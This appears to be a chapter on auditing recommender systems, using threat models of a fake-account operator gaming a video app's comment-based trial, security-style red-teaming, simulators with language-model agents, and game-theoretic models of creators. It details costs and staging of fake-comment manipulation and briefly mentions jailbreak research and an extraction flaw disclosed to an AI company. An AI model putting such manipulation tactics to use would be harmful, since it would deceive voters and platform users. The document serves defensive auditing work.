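A threat model can easily give the simulated operator too much knowledge. Engineers who know that the app requires 50 comments for a clip to spread may give the operator this number without thinking. A real operator would have to find it by adding different numbers of comments to test clips and watching which ones spread. If the threshold is between 1 and 100 and the results are clear, halving the range each time finds it in about seven clips. Real results vary with the audience, so the search would take longer, but secrecy alone offers little protection here. An auditor can run the simulation once with a realistic operator and once with an operator who knows everything.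 The second run gives a rough idea of the harm if the information leaks.

The field for actions lists everything the actor can do, including things the platform forbids. It should also cover actions that bypass the ranking, since an operator could take over a popular creator's account or pay for political advertising. The Commission included paid content in the TikTok case, which shows why a test of the recommender alone might be too narrow. For each action, the auditor notes whether the rules allow it, because this affects which remedies are available.

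The budget covers money, time and accounts. Suppose 4% of real viewers comment on the operator's clips. A trial with 500 viewers then brings in 20 comments, and the operator needs 30 more. If the app counts comments from anyone who opens the clip, 30 fake accounts can supply them for €6, at an invented price of €0.20 per account.

Now suppose the app counts only comments from the 500 viewers it chose for the trial, and that it chooses them at random from a million accounts. Let x be the share of fake accounts in that million. All the fake accounts comment, and so do 4% of the real ones, so the operator reaches the threshold on average when:

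500x + 0.04 × 500(1 − x) = 50

This gives x = 0.0625, so the operator needs 62,500 accounts, which cost €12,500 at the same price. If the app removes all the accounts after one clip, each successful clip costs the full €12,500. If the accounts last for a hundred clips, the cost falls to €125 per clip, so the defence depends heavily on how quickly the app finds and removes them. A threat model needs current market prices for accounts on that platform and in that country. At ten times the assumed price, the original trick would still cost only €60, but the harder version would cost €125,000, which would rule out most small operators.

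The last field, what counts as success, needs two thresholds. The first defines when the actor has succeeded, for example when at least five of ten clips pass the trial for less than €1,000. The second defines when the audit should report a problem, for example when those clips make up more than 1% of the election videos that first-time voters see. Both are needed because an actor could get every clip through the trial and still reach almost nobody if viewers scroll past. The auditor should set both before the first run, because an auditor who sets them afterwards may be tempted to make the result look good or alarming.

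After writing several threat models, the auditor can rank them by how likely each exploit is and how much harm it would do, as Sinha and colleagues recommend. Suppose the fake-account operation has a 10% chance of occurring and would show misleading clips to two million people, so the expected number of people reached is 200,000. If creators are 90% likely to start posting more falsehoods, and these would reach 500,000 people, the expected number is 450,000. The creators rank first by this count, but the fake accounts could rank higher if their clips do more harm per person, as a misleading election clip might compared with a false cooking tip.

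### Running the audit like a security exercise

Security teams model an attacker's "tactics, techniques and procedures", roughly what the attacker is trying to do at each stage and how. For the Romanian scenario, an auditor might divide the operation into five stages. The operator buys accounts, makes them look ordinary by watching cookery videos for two weeks, tests a few clips, pushes the candidate's clips and replaces any accounts the app removes. The app could interrupt the operation at any stage. A simulation that begins with the push would miss the two weeks when hundreds of new accounts watched the same cookery videos, which is perhaps the easiest time to catch them.

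A catalogue of known methods saves each team from starting from scratch. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording flaws that have no complete fix as classes, and listing specific versions of them separately. In the video app's catalogue, "buying early reactions" could be a class, with fake comments during the trial and fake likes in the first hour as separate entries under it. If the app fixes one entry, the class stays open, so the team knows to look for other versions.

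This approach also discourages auditors from choosing an exploit because it is technically interesting. Sinha and colleagues report that some research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules) has been criticized for ignoring easier ways to get the same material, such as a web search. An auditor of recommenders could make the same mistake by spending a month training a program to time its posts perfectly when €6 worth of comments would be enough. Security teams usually address the easy routes first because attackers usually try them first.

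Before a test starts, the security team and its host agree on rules of engagement, which set out the scope, threat model, legal position and limits on the team. For the video app, the rules might confine simulated accounts to an internal copy, forbid contact with real voters and name someone who can stop the test immediately. The rules also cover what happens to the results. Sinha and colleagues want the host to legally protect testers who act in good faith and to allow publication after a grace period. They want testers to stay within the agreed limits and report their findings responsibly.

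Under the Act, the head of compliance at a very large platform is a natural recipient for those reports. This person must be independent of operational staff and report directly to the management body, which alone can approve their removal. An engineer whose bonus depends on growth in comments may be less receptive to evidence that comments are easy to fake.

Auditors sometimes have to disclose a weakness to other companies as well. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too. Short-video apps tend to copy each other's features, so a trick that exploits how one app tests new clips may well work on a competitor's app.

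### Where the comparison with security breaks down

A conventional security team often looks for ways to do something the system should forbid, such as reading another user's messages. But many exploits of a recommender, such as the Reply Girls' tactic, use only permitted actions. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't include these exploits, so the threat model has to describe a harmful result.

Such exploits also tend to remain possible after a fix. Once the video app counts only comments from the 500 trial viewers, an operator with €1,000 could buy 5,000 accounts and add only two or three comments to an average trial. But the operator could make the clips more provocative. If 10% of real viewers comment, the clip reaches 50 comments without any fake accounts. Removing comments from the ranking would stop this, but the app would lose information about viewers' interests, and creators would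 try to exploit another signal.

Security teams face this difficulty too. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of processor flaws with no general fix, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure internet routing protocol that is too widespread to replace. The industry fixes particular exploits where it can, combines several defences and tries to make attacks more expensive. The same approach suits a recommender. By this standard, raising the operator's cost from €6 to €12,500 is an improvement, even though someone with enough money can still succeed.

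Security methods are harder to apply when the strategic behaviour is legitimate. For example, an association of 300 diabetes patients might agree to comment on each new clip about insulin prices. Before the fix, 30 of them could get a clip through the trial just as the fake accounts did. After the fix, the trial's 500 viewers would include fewer than one member on average. Some people will welcome this because it treats all organised groups alike, while others will think the patients have lost a fair way of drawing attention to a problem. The auditor can measure how much exposure the patients lose, but whether that loss is acceptable is a policy question. The simulation should include such groups so that the company sees the loss before it ships the fix.

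A good recommender should let people adjust their own feeds. According to Qazinform, the Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button was not effective enough and that the feed prioritized viewing time over users' stated wishes. For simulated users who try to adjust their own feeds, the audit should report a problem when their strategy fails.

### Is AI red-teaming a branch of security?

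Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, and that teams should combine both kinds of expertise. Real attackers take the easiest route, whether through a model or ordinary software. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, so a team that tests only the model may miss flaws.

Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI systems differ in kind from other software and need separate arrangements for reporting flaws and rewarding the people who find them. Its supporters fear that adopting cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has already absorbed the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and that building new institutions would cost more than extending the existing ones.

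Their evidence comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported planning before the engagement, scanning for weaknesses or analysing vulnerabilities in the way security teams do, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. This is good evidence that the two groups work separately, at least in what they publish. It doesn't show that a combined team would find more problems. Testing that would require giving the same system to combined and separate teams and comparing the results.

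The claim fits the operator of fake accounts well. The operator has a goal and a budget, adapts to defences, and may well steal accounts or attack the app's software if that is cheaper than fooling the ranking, so a team that knew only about ranking models would be poorly prepared.

Threat modeling works less well for creators. If ten thousand of them each make their titles slightly more misleading, nobody is attacking the app, and a profile of any one creator would look harmless. Sinha and colleagues discuss unexpected interactions between components, but security practice provides no theory of how thousands of competing creators will settle on what to post.

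Another difficulty is that security teams usually work for the organisation they protect. Sinha and colleagues ask the red team to prioritise the host's goals, which makes sense when both sides want to keep thieves out. But a platform may be ambivalent about an exploit that increases viewing time. Martin quotes a Commission official who said the TikTok investigation was "addressing a business model" based on engagement. If the company alone decides what counts as harm, the audit could leave out the exploits that earn it money.

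Sinha and colleagues recognise that cyber red-teaming has concentrated on harm to organisations, and they advise teams to consult psychologists or sociologists where people may be harmed. That would improve the assessment, but the host organisation would still set the goals. An auditor of a recommender would do better to run the exercise with security methods and take the list of harms from the law and the people affected. The model of competing creators has to come from game theory.

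### Four completed threat models

The table fills in the fields for four actors on the video app, before the app restricts which comments it counts. The numbers are invented, and the operator's budget again assumes €0.20 per account.

| Field | Person curating their own feed | Creator seeking reach | Coordinated group | Operator of fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What to protect** | The person's control over what they see | Viewers' satisfaction and honest creators' exposure | Other users' influence on what becomes popular | Voters' ability to judge each candidate's support |
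| **Goal** | See fewer weight-loss videos within a week | Double the average views per clip in a month | Get one campaign clip a day through the trial | Get ten clips about a candidate through the trial before polling day |
| **Knowledge** | Their own feed and a rough idea of what each button does | Their own view counts and tips from other creators | View counts pooled by members | Results of test clips, and in a second run the exact threshold |
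| **Actions** | Skip videos, search for other topics, click "Not interested" | Change topics and titles, provoke comments | Comment together, report rivals' clips | Buy accounts, automate comments, replace removed accounts |
| **Within the app's rules?** | Yes | Yes, unless the clips break content rules | Comments yes, false reports no | No |
| **Budget** | Ten minutes a day | Twenty hours of work a week | 300 members with one real account each | €1,000, enough for 5,000 accounts |
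| **Actor succeeds if** | Weight-loss videos fall by 80% | Average views double | A clip passes the trial on at least half the days | At least five of the ten clips pass |
| **Audit reports a problem if** | The videos fall by less than half, or return within a month | Falsehoods' share of the feed rises by more than five percentage points | False reports remove a rival's permitted clip, or the group's clips displace ones that other viewers rate higher | The clips exceed 1% of the election videos that first-time voters see |

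## Choosing a test environment and building the simulated user

To simulate the fake-account operator from the threat model, an auditor needs a system for the operator to act on and a program that chooses the operator's actions. The auditor chooses the system first because it limits what the program can do.

### Four test environments

The cheapest option is to train a recommender on public data, which doesn't require a platform's permission. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) trained models on data from 943 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and 13,698 users of the music service LastFM. They then calculated what content each model would encourage creators to make. But a model trained on film ratings has no comments and no trial of new clips, so the operator would have nothing to attack.

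Public data, like a company's own logs, reflect the influence of an earlier recommender. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) trained recommendation algorithms on data gathered by different recommenders. If the earlier recommender had steered simulated users towards items they did not originally favour, the new one tended to do the same.

A simulated platform adds users who respond, and the auditor can build in any feature the scenario needs, such as the 500-viewer trial. The auditor can rerun it thousands of times without harming anyone, but the results depend on assumptions, such as that 4% of viewers comment. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, argues that failure in simulation is strong evidence against a recommender working well in the real world. That seems right for an audit as long as the failure doesn't depend on an odd assumption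 about users. A pass in simulation is much weaker evidence that the recommender is safe, because the simulated operator may have failed only because the auditor left out a feature that a real operator would exploit.

An isolated copy runs the company's own software away from real users, as Facebook's WW did. It requires the company's consent and a lot of its engineers' time. If fake comments get a clip through the trial in the copy, the company can't object that the auditor misunderstood the code, though the viewers' reactions are still simulated.

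Real people respond only on the live platform. Krauth explains that experiments there are rare because they can require work from several teams and may lose revenue, and because most outside researchers see only public data. A successful test could also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, for example by showing a misleading election clip to 20,000 voters.

| Environment | Access needed | Main cost | What is real | What a successful exploit shows |
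|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with public data | The dataset | Computing time | Users' past behaviour | This type of model rewards the tactic |
| Simulated platform | None, though company figures help | Building and checking the simulated viewers | Only what the auditor copies from evidence | The exploit follows from the stated assumptions |
| Isolated copy | The company's consent | Engineers' time and computing | The software | The company's software allows the exploit |
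| Live platform | Accounts, and often permission | Risk to real users, slow results | The software and the people | The exploit worked there at that time |

A sensible approach is to start with the cheapest environment that contains the part of the platform named in the scenario, then repeat any successful exploit in a more realistic one. For example, the operator might succeed on the simulated platform but fail on a copy of the real app because the app ignores comments from accounts less than a week old. The auditor would then add that rule to the simulation and let the operator try again.

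### What existing simulators model

Auditors can often adapt an existing simulator. In *T-RECS* (2021), Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues reviewed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and similar systems and found that 12 had used software written for that study alone, which made the results hard to reproduce. They and others have since released general-purpose tools. Most of these tools are meant for people who want to build a better recommender, which affects how the tools model users.

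In Google's RecSim (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019), for example, one component generates items with visible features, such as length, and hidden ones, such as quality. Another generates users with interests and limited time. A choice model determines what each user picks from a list, and the user's interests or satisfaction can then change. The "agent" in RecSim is the recommender, which learns by reinforcement learning while the users follow rules set by the developer. In an adversarial audit, the user needs to learn instead, and the recommender needs to stay as the company built it.

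Mladenov and Hsu say that RecSim does not explicitly aim to reproduce every aspect of user behaviour accurately. Their later post, *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (2021), presents a successor intended to narrow the gap between simulation and real applications. Even so, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) calls the user models in both versions, and in several similar tools, "overly simplistic". *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) defends simple users, pointing out that modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, whereas purpose-built test users can still reveal how a recommender behaves in extreme cases. This defence works well for simulating an operator with one goal and a budget, but less well for simulating the ordinary viewers, whose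 reactions decide how far the operator's clips spread.

Krauth's experiments with a simulator called RecLab show how much those reactions matter. He tested eleven recommendation algorithms in six environments, most of them with 1,000 users and 1,700 items. In one environment, users like a topic more each time they see it and like all the others slightly less, but they get bored if they see too much of one topic in a short time. An algorithm that recommended the most popular items to everyone did much better over time in this environment because it changed what users liked. Their average liking for two topics rose from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 5. When Krauth kept users' preferences fixed, the same algorithm did no better than random recommendations. Since one assumption about users can change the result this much, an auditor should test an exploit against more than one kind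 of simulated user.

Krauth also found some support for ordinary tests on recorded data, since algorithms with a higher nDCG on that data tended to get better ratings from the simulated users in all six environments. But none of those users tried to influence the recommender, so the finding does not extend to strategic users.

T-RECS, a tool by Lucherini and colleagues, also includes creators, and researchers can define what the creators want and how that changes. At each step the model predicts scores and shows each user a list, the users choose, and the system records their choices and updates itself. T-RECS stores users' actual preferences separately from the predicted ones, so an auditor can check whether an exploit left viewers with things they didn't want. But its steps don't represent equal lengths of time, so the auditor has to add a calendar to find out whether ten clips pass the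 trial before polling day.

KuaiSim (2023) is closer to the video app because its users can comment. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026), it models clicks, long views, likes, comments, follows, forwards and dislikes, and determines when a user leaves. Its standard version uses the public KuaiRand dataset. The paper found that clicks in the simulator varied little between users, while likes depended more on individual taste. An auditor who judged a clickbait exploit by KuaiSim's clicks alone could therefore miss that some users fall for it more than others.

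### Language-model environments

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) notes that simulators with fixed rules lack the variety and adaptability of real users. Many researchers now use language models instead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe an early example, Agent4Rec, in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*. Agent4Rec has 1,000 agents, all running on an early ChatGPT model. For the film version, ChatGPT writes each agent's profile from 25 films that a real MovieLens user rated. The profile also records how active that person was, how closely their ratings followed the average and how many genres they watched.

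An Agent4Rec agent sees one page of films at a time. It chooses what to watch, rates it, and stores the event and its simulated feelings, such as satisfaction or fatigue. It can then move to another page or leave, and after leaving it answers interview questions about the recommendations. The researchers removed films whose genre the language model got wrong, to reduce the risk of agents responding to invented facts.

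OASIS, a 2024 simulator, models social networks based on X and Reddit, using language-model agents that both read and write posts. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes two similar simulators, Unicoon and PolicySim, in which the connections between agents change while a recommender distributes posts. PolicySim also models policies that control exposure, which could help an auditor compare fixes.

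*PsyBer-Agent* (2026) uses WebSim, a small website that runs on the researcher's own computer and records which items an agent sees and clicks. Researchers can swap the recommender without rebuilding the site, so they can easily run the same agent against an old and a new ranking.

The recommender in such an environment may have little in common with a real one. *MIDSim* (2026) simulates how information spreads on social media and has a language model rank posts by relevance and quality. It doesn't aim to reproduce any particular platform's recommender. An operator who learned to beat that ranking would have learned what appeals to a language model, which might not work on TikTok.

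### Imitation and strategy

Agent4Rec is designed to predict what a real person would think of a film they haven't rated. *SR-Agent* (2026) says that studies of this kind mainly simulate users' responses to evaluate or train recommenders. Such an agent could imitate a viewer very convincingly without being strategic. It watches a film because its profile suggests that the person would like it, without considering how this will change the next page of recommendations.

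An agent acts strategically only if its objective depends on the recommender's response and it sees enough of that response to learn from it. Suppose an auditor tells a language-model agent to act as a 30-year-old supporter of the Romanian candidate and use the video app normally. The agent will probably like some clips and comment on a few. If the app raises the number of comments needed to pass the trial from 50 to 70, the agent has no reason to act differently. If the auditor instead tells the agent to get ten clips through the trial for less than €1,000, and shows it the result after each clip, it has a reason to buy more comments when clips start to fail.

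An agent with a hostile role may still have little room for strategy. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulates organised influence campaigns with language-model agents. In each round, an agent received up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half drawn at random from other accounts. A random number decided whether the agent took an action such as posting, liking or following, and the language model wrote the content. The agents could not choose to do nothing, and they could not make a post more likely to appear in the random half of a feed. This design can show how a campaign's messages develop, but not how an operator would time its activity to exploit a ranking.

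The language model in a simulated user may not determine what that user likes. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes one system, the Agentic Feedback Loop, in which a separate trained model determines the user's preferences and the language model only puts them into words, so a fluent explanation from such an agent is not evidence that it reached its choice by reasoning.

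An auditor can check whether an agent is learning from the recommender by running a second copy and shuffling the results it receives, so that it sees one clip's outcome attached to another clip. If both copies do equally well, the first wasn't using the recommender's response.

### Specifying the simulated user

The threat model already lists the operator's goal, knowledge, actions and budget. To turn these into a program, the auditor has to specify them exactly and add a memory and a rule for learning. For the version of the app that counts comments from anyone, the operator might look like this:

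- Objective: earn €20 for each campaign clip that passes the trial
- Actions: post a clip and buy from 0 to 80 comments for it
- Observations: the views and comments on its own clips, but not the app's threshold
- Memory: the result of every earlier clip
- Budget: €1,000 for ten campaign clips and any test clips, at €0.20 per comment
- Learning rule: after each clip, use the results so far to choose the next number of comments

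The €20 is an invented value that puts a successful clip in the same unit as money, so that the program can compare the two. If a successful clip were worth only €5, the operator would do better to buy nothing, so the auditor should try several values and report where the behaviour changes.

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing the next action from everything the user has observed and done so far. Let aₜ be the action at step t, c(aₜ) its cost and rₜ the reward that follows. With T steps and a budget of B, the user's problem is:

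maximise over π: E[(r₁ − c(a₁)) + (r₂ − c(a₂)) + … + (r_T − c(a_T))]

subject to: c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(a_T) ≤ B

E is the average over chance events, such as which viewers the app picks for a trial. The problem is strategic because the reward depends on what the recommender does with the clip.

With 30 bought comments, as in the threat model, an average clip just reaches the threshold of 50. But the number of real comments varies, so only about 53% of clips pass. The expected gain per clip depends on how many comments the operator buys:

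- 30 comments: 0.53 × €20 − €6 = €4.60
- 35 comments: 0.90 × €20 − €7 = €11.00
- 40 comments: 0.996 × €20 − €8 = €11.92
- 50 comments: 1 × €20 − €10 = €10.00

Of these four, 40 comments per clip is the best choice. An auditor who used only averages would estimate the price of a clip at €6, but an operator who wanted reliable results would pay €8. With only €70 for ten clips, the operator could afford 35 comments for each and would expect nine clips to pass.

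### Finding the policy

The simplest policy is a fixed rule, such as "buy 40 comments for every clip". The auditor takes the rule from a real case or makes it up, so there is no need to search for one. The audit only needs enough repeated runs to average out chance. Lucherini and colleagues, replicating an earlier simulation study, ran 400 trials per recommender in each of two training modes. Fixed rules are best for checking a known exploit and for comparing platforms.

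Simulated users that don't adapt can make a fix look better than it is. If the app raises the threshold to 70, an operator who still buys 40 comments will get only about 2% of clips through, and the exploit will seem to be gone. An operator who adapts can buy 60 comments for €12 and get nearly all clips through again.

When the auditor has access to the model's internals, gradient ascent can find a better policy. A gradient shows how much the score would change for a small change in each input. Ana's embedding from the first section is (0.9, 0.2), so adding 0.1 to a video's cooking number raises her score by 0.09, while adding 0.1 to its politics number raises it by 0.02. Gradient ascent changes all the inputs slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. One gradient calculation covers every number in an embedding, even if there are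 50.

Hron and colleagues used gradient ascent to optimize the policies of creators competing for exposure. They allowed up to 50,000 steps per run, with ten runs for each of five trained versions of a recommender. These steps are calculations on the auditor's computer and don't require posting videos. Several runs are necessary because the method can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even when a very different one would do better.

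Gradient ascent also works poorly with sudden thresholds. If a clip has 30 comments and needs 50, adding one doesn't change whether it passes, so the gradient gives no direction. Another problem is that the method can find an ideal embedding that no real video has. Hron and colleagues consider full control over the embedding perhaps their least realistic assumption, since creators can change a video's features but often don't know how this will affect its embedding. Gradient ascent is therefore most useful for finding what a model would reward in the worst case. The auditor then has to check whether anyone could make such a video.

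An auditor who sees only outputs can use black-box search, which tries different policies and keeps those that score best. It needs a list of options and a score for each run. Estimating a pass rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 clips, so comparing five options, such as buying 20, 30, 35, 40 or 50 comments, takes about 500. Methods that drop poor options early need fewer. Black-box search suits problems with a few settings, such as the number of comments and the hour of posting, but it misses anything outside the list. It also becomes slow when choices combine, because ten decisions with three options each give 59,049 possible plans.

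Reinforcement learning is better suited to long sequences in which an action's benefit comes much later. For example, an operator might spend two weeks making new accounts look ordinary, long before any clip passes. The program tries whole campaigns and learns which early actions lead to later success. It needs an environment that can restart automatically, and it may need many thousands of runs, so it is rarely practical on a live platform. It can also learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation. If the simulation leaves out the cost of replacement accounts, the simulated operator may waste accounts and appear far more dangerous than a real one. The auditor should replay the most successful campaigns and check that each step would be possible in reality.

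A language-model agent starts with a goal, a description of the available actions and a log of past results, and plans in words. It may need only a handful of trials because its training data includes some information about how people use social media. It could suggest putting a deliberate mistake in a clip's title so that viewers comment to correct it. It is the best choice when the actions are open-ended, such as writing titles or inventing a new tactic. Auditors can also step in during a run. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes CSHI, a simulator that lets people edit a user's profile and intervene at different stages.

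These agents are slow, however. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, each round took about an hour on a machine with two graphics processors. Comparing two rankings over twenty rounds, with ten repeats of each, would therefore take 400 hours, or almost 17 days. Language models are also likely to overlook tactics that people rarely write about, and a numerical search is better at deciding whether to post 35 or 40 comments. Some models may refuse to plan a deceptive campaign, but a refusal is not evidence that the recommender is safe. Evidence cited in *SR-Agent* suggests that language models can differ systematically from people. This matters more for simulated viewers than for a simulated operator, because the auditor can test the operator's tactics directly.

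### The common loop

All five approaches fit the same loop. The differences are mainly in how the program revises the policy.

```
policy = starting policy
best_policy = none
best_score = minus infinity

repeat:
    scores = []
    for each repeated run:
        reset the environment, memory and budget
        total = 0
        while the campaign is not over:
            action = policy(memory)                 # act
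            if cost(action) > budget: end this run
            response = environment(action)          # observe
            total = total + reward(response) - cost(action)
            budget = budget - cost(action)
            add action and response to memory
        add total to scores                         # score

    if average(scores) > best_score:
        best_policy = policy
        best_score = average(scores)

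    policy = revise(policy, scores, memory)         # revise
until scores stop improving or trials run out       # stop

test best_policy on new runs and report that result
```

A fixed rule goes through the outer loop once. Gradient ascent changes the policy by a small calculated step, black-box search picks another candidate, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy based on the rewards, and a language-model agent reads the log and writes a new plan.

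The final test uses new runs because the best score in a search is partly luck. A policy that passes the trial half the time has about a 3% chance of passing five times in a row. If a search tests fifty such policies on five clips each, at least one will probably get a perfect score.

The auditor also has to decide whether the simulated operator pays for the search. In the loop above, the budget resets before every run, so the operator learns from failed campaigns for free. Comparing the five comment quantities with 500 clips would cost a real operator about €3,500, which is over the €1,000 budget. A real operator would need a rougher method, such as buying ten more comments after each failure and stopping once three clips in a row have passed. The auditor can also simulate an operator who does this, with the test clips paid for out of the €1,000, and report the result alongside that of the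 fully searched policy. The difference between the two results is roughly what an operator would gain by buying the answer from someone who had already done the search.

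## Simulating creators who compete for exposure

In 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained that an update to Facebook's main feed was boosting junk and divisive content. In Poland the same update led to more negative political messaging. Hron and colleagues cite this episode as a reason to study how creators will respond to a ranking before deploying it. Their "pre-deployment audit" uses game theory to predict what content a recommender would encourage creators to make.

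A/B tests are poorly suited to measuring how creators respond to a new ranking. A small test gives creators little reason to change, and a company can't split creators into two groups as easily as it can split viewers. To put one cook under the new ranking and her rival under the old one, it would have to show each cook to only some viewers, which cuts both off from part of their audience. Creators also need time to notice a change and make new videos, so a two-week test may end before they respond. Hron and colleagues say that anyone using current A/B methods therefore has to avoid causal claims about creators.

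### The exposure game

In the exposure game, each of n creators makes one item. The item is an embedding sᵢ of length 1, so all possible items lie on the surface of a sphere. Without the fixed length, a creator could beat everyone by making every number in the embedding larger, which doesn't happen on real platforms. Each user has an embedding c, and the user's score for an item is the inner product ⟨c, sᵢ⟩, as in Ana's case. The probability that the recommender shows the user creator i's item is:

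pᵢ(c) = exp(⟨c, sᵢ⟩/τ) / [exp(⟨c, s₁⟩/τ) + … + exp(⟨c, sₙ⟩/τ)]

This formula is called a softmax. The temperature τ determines how much of a user's attention goes to the highest-scoring item. As τ approaches 0, that item gets all of it, and at a very high τ all items get nearly equal shares. A high τ can represent exploration, in which the recommender shows some lower-scoring items to learn how users react, or users who scroll past the first result.

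Creator i's exposure, uᵢ, is the average of pᵢ(c) over all users, and each creator tries to maximize it. The exposures add up to 1, so a creator can gain exposure only if others lose it. In a Nash equilibrium, no creator can gain by changing only their own item. The items in an equilibrium therefore show what the algorithm rewards once competitors have responded. This can differ from what gets the most exposure today, since a popular type of video brings each creator less exposure when everyone makes it.

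### Two creators and two tastes

Suppose 60% of users have the taste (1, 0) and 40% have the taste (0, 1). The average taste is (0.6, 0.4), which becomes (0.832, 0.555) when scaled to length 1. Two creators each make an item at that point and get an exposure of 0.500. One of them then considers moving to the majority taste, (1, 0).

A majority user would score the moved item at 1 and the rival's at 0.832. A minority user would score them at 0 and 0.555. With these scores, the softmax gives the moving creator the following exposure:

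- At τ = 1: 0.6 × 0.542 + 0.4 × 0.365 = 0.471
- At τ = 0.1: 0.6 × 0.843 + 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.507

At τ = 1, the move reduces the creator's exposure because majority users only slightly favour the better match. At τ = 0.1, they favour it strongly, and the exposure gained from them outweighs the loss of almost every minority user. The move increases exposure once τ falls below about 0.106.

The average is also the only place where these two creators could both settle on a single item. The gradient of a creator's exposure is 1/τ times the average of pᵢ(c)(1 − pᵢ(c))c over users, so users who are split between the items affect it most. With two creators, p₂ = 1 − p₁, so both have the same gradient. In an equilibrium each item must point along its creator's gradient, so the two items must coincide. Every user then divides their attention equally between the items and has equal weight in the gradient,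 which therefore points toward the average taste. When τ = 0.1, a creator at the average gains by leaving, so no such equilibrium exists.

The creators could instead keep moving in response to each other indefinitely. After the first creator moves to (1, 0), the second gets the most exposure, 0.624, at about (0.974, 0.225), which is close to the first but leans towards the minority. If they keep taking turns to choose their best response, they edge back towards the average until one of them can again get more exposure by jumping to the majority taste.

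### How temperature changes the outcome

A pure equilibrium, in which each creator sticks to one item, may not exist. Hron and colleagues prove that every exposure game has a mixed equilibrium, in which creators choose items at random with fixed probabilities. These probabilities can also represent the shares of time a creator devotes to different kinds of content.

They also prove that a high temperature τ makes creators cluster. For any small amount ε, there is a temperature above which no creator can gain more than ε/τ by leaving the average taste if all the others stay there. Items that do at least as well as the average also lie closer to it as τ rises.

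A company that adds exploration to help niche creators might instead discourage people from becoming niche creators. Suppose that ten creators share the 60/40 audience and all make the average item, so each has an exposure of 0.100. If one of them switches to the minority taste, their exposure falls to 0.087 at τ = 1 but rises to 0.362 at τ = 0.1. At the higher temperature, which produces more exploration, the recommender shows the niche item to only 15% of the minority because it keeps showing them the other nine. At the lower temperature, it shows the niche item to 91% of them.

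A low temperature doesn't guarantee variety either. With two creators and τ = 0, both can settle at the majority taste, where each gets 0.500 of the exposure and neither gains by moving. Nobody then serves the other 40% of the audience. If there is a third creator, it can serve the minority and get 0.400 while the two majority creators get 0.300 each, and again none gains by moving. An auditor therefore has to estimate how many creators compete for an audience as well as how the ranking works.

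With more than two creators, Hron and colleagues also find what they call protective positioning. In one of their examples, four creators compete and two tastes are equally common. At a low temperature, two creators sit near each taste, but both pairs lean slightly towards the other taste to protect themselves against the competition there.

### Running the audit

To apply this to a real recommender, an auditor follows five steps.

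1. **Fit the recommender.** Hron and colleagues used matrix factorisation, a common way of learning embeddings from a table of ratings. They trained one version that allowed negative numbers in the embeddings and one that did not.
2. **Extract the user embeddings.** These become the fixed audience for which the simulated creators compete.
3. **Run gradient ascent for all creators at once.** Each creator tries to raise their own exposure, given where the others were a step earlier. After each move, the program scales the item back to length 1.
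4. **Test for a local equilibrium.** The program checks that no creator can gain by a small move in any direction. At such a point the gradient along the sphere is zero and exposure curves downwards on every side.
5. **Inspect the content.** The result is a set of embeddings, so the auditor looks for the real films, songs or videos closest to them and compares how well they suit different groups of users.

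Before a launch, the auditor would run the simulation with both the old and the new ranking. If the new ranking draws simulated creators towards embeddings near known junk, the company can change the ranking or tell its moderators what to expect.

Step 4 can miss large moves that would gain exposure, as the two-creator example shows. When both creators are at the average, every small move loses exposure, even at τ = 0.1, so the average passes the test. But a creator who jumped to the majority taste would gain exposure. Gradient ascent would also stop at the average, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the ranking encourages broadly appealing content.

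The auditor could reduce this risk by trying some large jumps, calculating how much exposure each creator would get by moving to each user's exact taste. With 100 creators and MovieLens's 943 users, a computer can quickly check all 94,300 trial positions. This would catch the mistake in the example, but it wouldn't prove that the result is an equilibrium.

The method also looks only for pure equilibria, because Hron and colleagues knew of no way to find mixed ones in games with many creators. At τ = 0, the only procedure they knew of could take exponential time. The search is therefore weakest at low temperatures, where creators have the most reason to specialise or keep changing strategy.

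### What the audit found in films and music

Hron and colleagues tested two types of matrix factorisation with embeddings of 3 and 50 dimensions, temperatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and groups of 10 and 100 creators. They ran each of the 24 combinations 50 times on both MovieLens and LastFM, for a total of 1,200 runs per dataset. The final experiments took five hours on 72 four-core machines, and the whole project used more than 50,000 hours of processor time.

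At τ = 1, the creators converged on the same point for both numbers of dimensions and creators, as the theory predicts. At lower temperatures, some runs produced several small clusters, which may partly result from the use of gradient ascent. Once two creators land on the same point, their gradients are identical, so gradient ascent can never separate them, whereas a real creator could notice a rival's copy and try something else.

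The researchers then checked whether the new items suited men or women better. For each MovieLens user, they found the new item with the highest predicted rating, after adjusting for the lengths of the embeddings. They took the median of these ratings among men and subtracted the median among women. The gap in favour of men was larger with 50 dimensions than with 3, presumably because a more detailed model lets creators target a group more precisely. The version without negative numbers consistently encouraged more biased content.

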